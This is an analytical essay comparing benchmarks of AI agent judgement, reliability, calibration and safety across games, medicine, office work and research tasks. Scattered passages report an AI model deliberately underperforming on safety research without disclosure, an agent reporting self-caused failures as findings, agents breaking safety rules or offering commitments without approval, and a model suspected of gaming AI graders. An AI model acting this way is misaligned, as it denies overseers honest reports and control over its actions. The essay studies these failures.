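Utah's prescribing pilots and the ARC-AGI-3 games both show how an AI system handles situations it has not seen before. Mistakes are more serious in the pilots, where a wrong prescription can harm a patient, than in the games, where a wrong key press uses up a move. The cases also differ in what is new to the system, how long it has to decide, and who finds its mistakes.

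| Case and capacity | What is new | Time to decide | Can people undo a mistake? | Who or what checks | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games: adapting | Unfamiliar mechanism, hidden goal | No limit | Yes | The game | Learning new software in a test copy |
| Diagnosis: acting on incomplete evidence | New mix of familiar findings | No limit in the tests | Often not | The recorded diagnosis | Taking histories, proposing tests |
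| Forecasting: knowing how sure to be | Future events | Until the question closes | Nothing to undo | Events | Estimating probabilities for people to use |
| Triage: ranking | New mix of symptoms, disputed priorities | No limit in the tests | Often not | Clinicians, or the patient's later course | Flagging patients for a nurse |
| Office inbox: noticing | Work nobody assigned | One simulated day | Mostly | Records before and after | Listing tasks with the message behind each |
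| Driverless cars: acting in time | Unexpected events on the road | Seconds or less | No | Investigators, after the crash | Braking alone, but not moving again after an unexplained collision |
| Shops: staying consistent | Familiar decisions that build on each other | Months | Mostly, if someone notices | The bank balance | Routine orders with weekly checks |
| Coworkers: knowing whose decision it is | Limits that nobody mentions | One simulated day | Not promises or leaks | A written list of checks | Routine reports, but not promises to customers |
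| Prescribing: several capacities, in stages | Patients who may not belong in the pilot | No urgent deadline | Usually for creams, not always for blood thinners | Physicians | The same version treating more patients of the same kind |

Results tend to be quickest to check where mistakes do the least harm. A player knows immediately when they have solved a level of a game, but a patient with a missed heart attack may go home before anyone notices the error. The highest scores therefore come from settings least like those where mistakes are irreversible.

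### How one weak capacity spoils another

Calibration matters beyond forecasting, because an agent's confidence can also determine when it asks for help and when it stops looking for evidence. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and its owner has it pass every case below 95% confidence to a person. The number of mistakes that person could catch depends on how the agent states its confidence:

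| Stated confidence | Cases passed on | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for 800 cases (8 wrong), 54% for the other 200 (92 wrong) | 200 | 92 |
| 90% for all 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99.9% for the same 800 cases, 97% for the other 200 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the top row is well calibrated and separates its good answers from its bad ones, so a person who checks 200 cases can catch 92 mistakes. An agent that is 90% sure of everything is also well calibrated, but its owner has to check either every case or none, and a threshold of 85% means checking none. The overconfident agent in the bottom row ranks its cases just as well as the agent in the top row, so an owner with a record of its past cases could raise the threshold to 98% and catch the same 92 mistakes.

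Overconfidence also makes an agent stop testing too early. In the earlier medical example, a second test was worth considering after a negative result because it could raise the chance of disease from 2.7% to 20%, above the 9% at which the doctor should treat. An agent that wrongly put the chance at 0.3% would correctly calculate that a positive result could raise it only to 2.6%. It would conclude that the second test could not change the decision, and close the case.

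Escalation also depends on noticing. Suppose an agent notices 98% of the decisions that need approval but asks for it in only 70% of the cases it notices, so that it asks in about 69% of the cases where it should. Perfect noticing would raise that figure only to 70%, while asking in 98% of the noticed cases would raise it to 96%. A company that works on whichever capacity is easiest to measure may therefore gain very little.

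Improving one capacity can weaken another. In *Gaia2*, longer reasoning made GPT-5 more accurate but caused it to miss deadlines. A more cautious agent asks more questions, which can tire the reviewer and lead to less careful answers.

### Does judgement come with general capability?

One view is that judgement needs no special treatment, because understanding a new situation is what general reasoning does. Results from 2026 strongly support this view. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, forecasting bots caught up with professionals, and the best score on CoworkerBench's simulated workdays more than tripled between models released in April and those released in November.

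Other tests show similar progress. Epoch AI has models play a board game called Earthborne Rangers, with eight practice games before two that count. Its first analysis found that models did not improve with practice. But since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average. The main score is the better of a model's two counted games, so it measures capability rather than consistency.

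The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept. When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still fell short on about five in six projects. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the models alone don't account for the whole gain.

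The most direct evidence for this view comes from *TasteVal* (2026), in which P-Zero Research tested judgement about experiments. It recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing each researcher, human or AI, used on experiments to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model had to choose each experiment before knowing its result, so the study tested its ability to act on incomplete evidence.

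These results count successes or average them. They leave open whether an agent that succeeds today will succeed tomorrow on the same task.

### Reliability as a separate property

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors do not treat reliability as a by-product of performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by researchers at Princeton University, applies their approach to agents. It divides reliability into four dimensions:

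- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The researchers measure consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

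(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Its overall score is the average over all tasks.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant jobs, which needed web searches and work with files, and 26 customer-service requests to an airline. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also had another model reword the instructions, made tools fail at random, renamed fields in the data, and asked the agents after each task how confident they were.

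Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline requests and barely at all on the assistant jobs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a job in more ways and uses a different one each time. Most models coped well with broken tools but could still fail when someone reworded a request.

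The dimensions did not improve together either. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but on the assistant jobs they became no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some became worse. As in the middle row of the confidence table, their average confidence would be right but would not show their owners which cases to check.

The researchers consider the objection that a capable enough model would need no separate test of reliability. They accept it only for a model that never fails, since such a model is bound to be consistent. If a model sometimes fails, its accuracy alone does not show whether the failures are erratic or confined to certain tasks.

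The newest models in this study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the study cannot show whether reliability jumped when adaptability did. It is also limited to two sets of tasks, each with a single harness.

### Newer models on everyday work

ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation and its partners released on 24 November, partly fills that gap. It has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to agents. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a folder of 188 files, such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets, some of them out of date. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports 53,100 runs of 12 models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of its attempts.

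*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that Astra solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% every time. It therefore solved about 26% of the tasks in only some attempts and never solved about 25%. With an independent 62.5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would have solved 95% at least once and only 24% every time. Roughly two thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it never solved, which helps an owner who can find out what those tasks have in common. A language model judged each run only once, so some of the variation may come from the judge.

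Agents that did a task correctly did not always do it safely. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts 2,589 safety failures among the 26,151 runs that otherwise met the requirements, or about one in ten. These runs seem to have been safer than the rest, but an owner who checked only the finished work would have missed their safety failures.

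BenchFlow's *ClawsBench*, an older comparison of six models, found an even weaker link. The Claude Opus model completed the most tasks (63%) but also tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions (23%).

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, then graded the results by the standards they set for employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and her co-authors would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general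 capability, met the employee standard.

Supporters of the first view can reply that agents are still catching up. Epoch AI, for example, already uses a model for some of its basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. These supporters may prove right, but a company that deploys an agent now has to deal with the present failure rate.

### Monitoring one's own thinking

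A different explanation is that many failures of judgement have a common cause. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue in *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article in a cognitive science journal, that AI systems have become smarter without becoming equally wise. They define wisdom by the problems it solves, which calculation cannot settle because the goals have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation lies far outside experience.

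People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about cause and effect, and formal analysis. These methods often conflict, as the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. Using them wisely also requires managing them, which Johnson and colleagues call metacognition. This involves getting the information a method needs, choosing between methods that disagree, and checking whether the result is plausible. Johnson and colleagues describe a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history. She recognises a gap in her knowledge, finds someone who can fill it, and considers whether his experience applies to this patient before accepting his view.

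This explanation fits failures that otherwise look unrelated. The agent that offered an advertiser a slot had not looked for the approval rule. Cruise's software misread a collision and relied on that reading when choosing between pulling over and staying put. During Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A plausibility check would probably have led it to suspect its own settings first.

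Poor self-monitoring could explain almost any failure, not only the many described here, which makes it a weak explanation. If it is the root cause, better monitoring should improve several capacities at once, and the evidence for that is mixed. In DEPUTYBENCH, when agents were given a list of checks to make first, their results on protected records became nearly perfect. Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors, which includes one who argues against the favourite diagnosis, helped GPT-5.5 on unusual cases but not on emergency cases. A monitor also needs something to compare the work with. Leading models that reviewed the advertiser runs without knowing the company's limits approved the offer every time.

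In the reliability study, calibration, which is a form of self-knowledge, improved while consistency hardly did. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. But an agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong is closer to what Johnson and colleagues mean, and that ability did not improve on the assistant jobs.

Monitoring alone may not be enough. Akinrele and colleagues treat it as one of five connected gaps, and point out that models can take in a new fact without revising the conclusions they drew from the old one. For example, a shop agent that discovers its stock count was wrong still has to reconsider the price cut it based on that count.

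Whichever explanation is correct, the safest course for a company is to measure reliability separately from capability. If more capable models turn out not to be more reliable, the company will learn that from repeated tests before its customers do, and otherwise it will have lost only the cost of testing. Researchers could help settle the question by running each new generation of models through the same repeated tests in the same harness. They could test the metacognitive explanation by training one version of a model to check its own work and seeing whether its stopping, escalation and long-term consistency all improve.

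### Capacities that agents have but do not use

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of ShellBench failures involved leaving something out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. To avoid most of these omissions, the agent needed to compare its answer with the request before sending it; a better search tool would not have helped.

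An agent may also use a capacity for one purpose and withhold it for another. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a capable model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

An omission in a dinner plan and covertly poor research call for different remedies. A checklist can remind an agent of a step it forgot, but it may do little for an agent that tends to do certain work badly. To find such a tendency, evaluators can give an agent the same task several times and change only its stated purpose. If the stated purpose is always the same, the agent could score well and the problem could go unnoticed.

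People who use the newest models complain of a similar gap between ability and behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that one early tester called it basically unusable. Such complaints come from people who chose to speak up, so they do not show how common the problem is. They also seem to conflict with the results of CoworkerBench, where the same model did best. One possible reason is that a CoworkerBench agent can find every limit in its files, while real users often don't write down what they want. Mowshowitz suggests another, that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

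### Which differences come from the tests

Some of the gaps between scores depend on how strictly researchers grade. In one ShellBench task, the agent recommends a restaurant for a group. Koc reports that agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met every requirement in only 152. In 331 attempts, the only fault was that the agent did not name the files behind the group's budget or timing. The success rate is 98% if only the choice of restaurant counts, but 29% under ShellBench's standard. The stricter standard makes sense when a person has to check the recommendation, and it would make even more sense for a payment.

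Three tests of research judgement give different results for a similar reason. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and counts an answer as correct if it matches the preference of experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test includes only the judgements they held with strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of about ten points either way from chance alone, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

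In TasteVal, by contrast, the best model beat the experts. A TasteVal agent gets the result of each experiment before it designs the next, and its score depends on the outcome. In TASTE, the model has no results to learn from and loses credit for disagreeing with people, even if the proposal it prefers would have worked better. One reader of the TASTE announcement also doubted that the set-up provided enough resources for a considered opinion.

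*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models with the papers that researchers later published. The models could identify the topics a field was working on but rarely proposed the concrete approaches its researchers took, and expert reviewers rated the proposals furthest behind on expected success. Together, the three tests suggest that models are better at improving an experiment once results arrive than at judging in advance which ideas are worth testing.

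The choice of tasks also affects scores. Epoch AI removed the chart-making task once a model could do it, so its test will tend to make agents look worse than they are across ordinary work. CoworkerBench will tend to do the same because its tasks were also selected. The ARC-AGI-3 games will tend to make agents look better than they are, because developers have had months to study the format.

Errors in the answer key can also distort a result. The airline test in the reliability study originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Where the key was wrong, an agent that answered correctly and confidently had looked overconfident. When the Princeton team dropped those 24 tasks, accuracy rose and calibration improved noticeably.

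Test design also explains why the harness seems to matter much more in the ARC-AGI-3 games than in ShellBench. Average scores in ShellBench's five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, whose foundation helped build the test. In the games, changing the harness moved some models' scores by 30 points or more. The ShellBench harnesses are all products that people use for everyday work, whereas the standard harness for the games discards the model's private reasoning after every move. The small range in ShellBench doesn't apply to harnesses that discard reasoning in this way, so a company should check what its own harness discards.

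Comparisons within a single test avoid many of these problems. In CoworkerBench, even the strongest configurations did much worse on discretion than on technical work, although the offices and the grader were the same for both. That difference is better evidence of uneven judgement than the gap between a model's scores on the games and on the workdays, because those scores are on unrelated scales.

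The cases also differ in feedback, time and reversibility, and no change in scoring would remove these differences. In a game, the player can see when a level is over. But if an agent's polite refusal reveals a secret to a colleague, the colleague may never mention it, and then neither the agent nor its owner gets any feedback to learn from.
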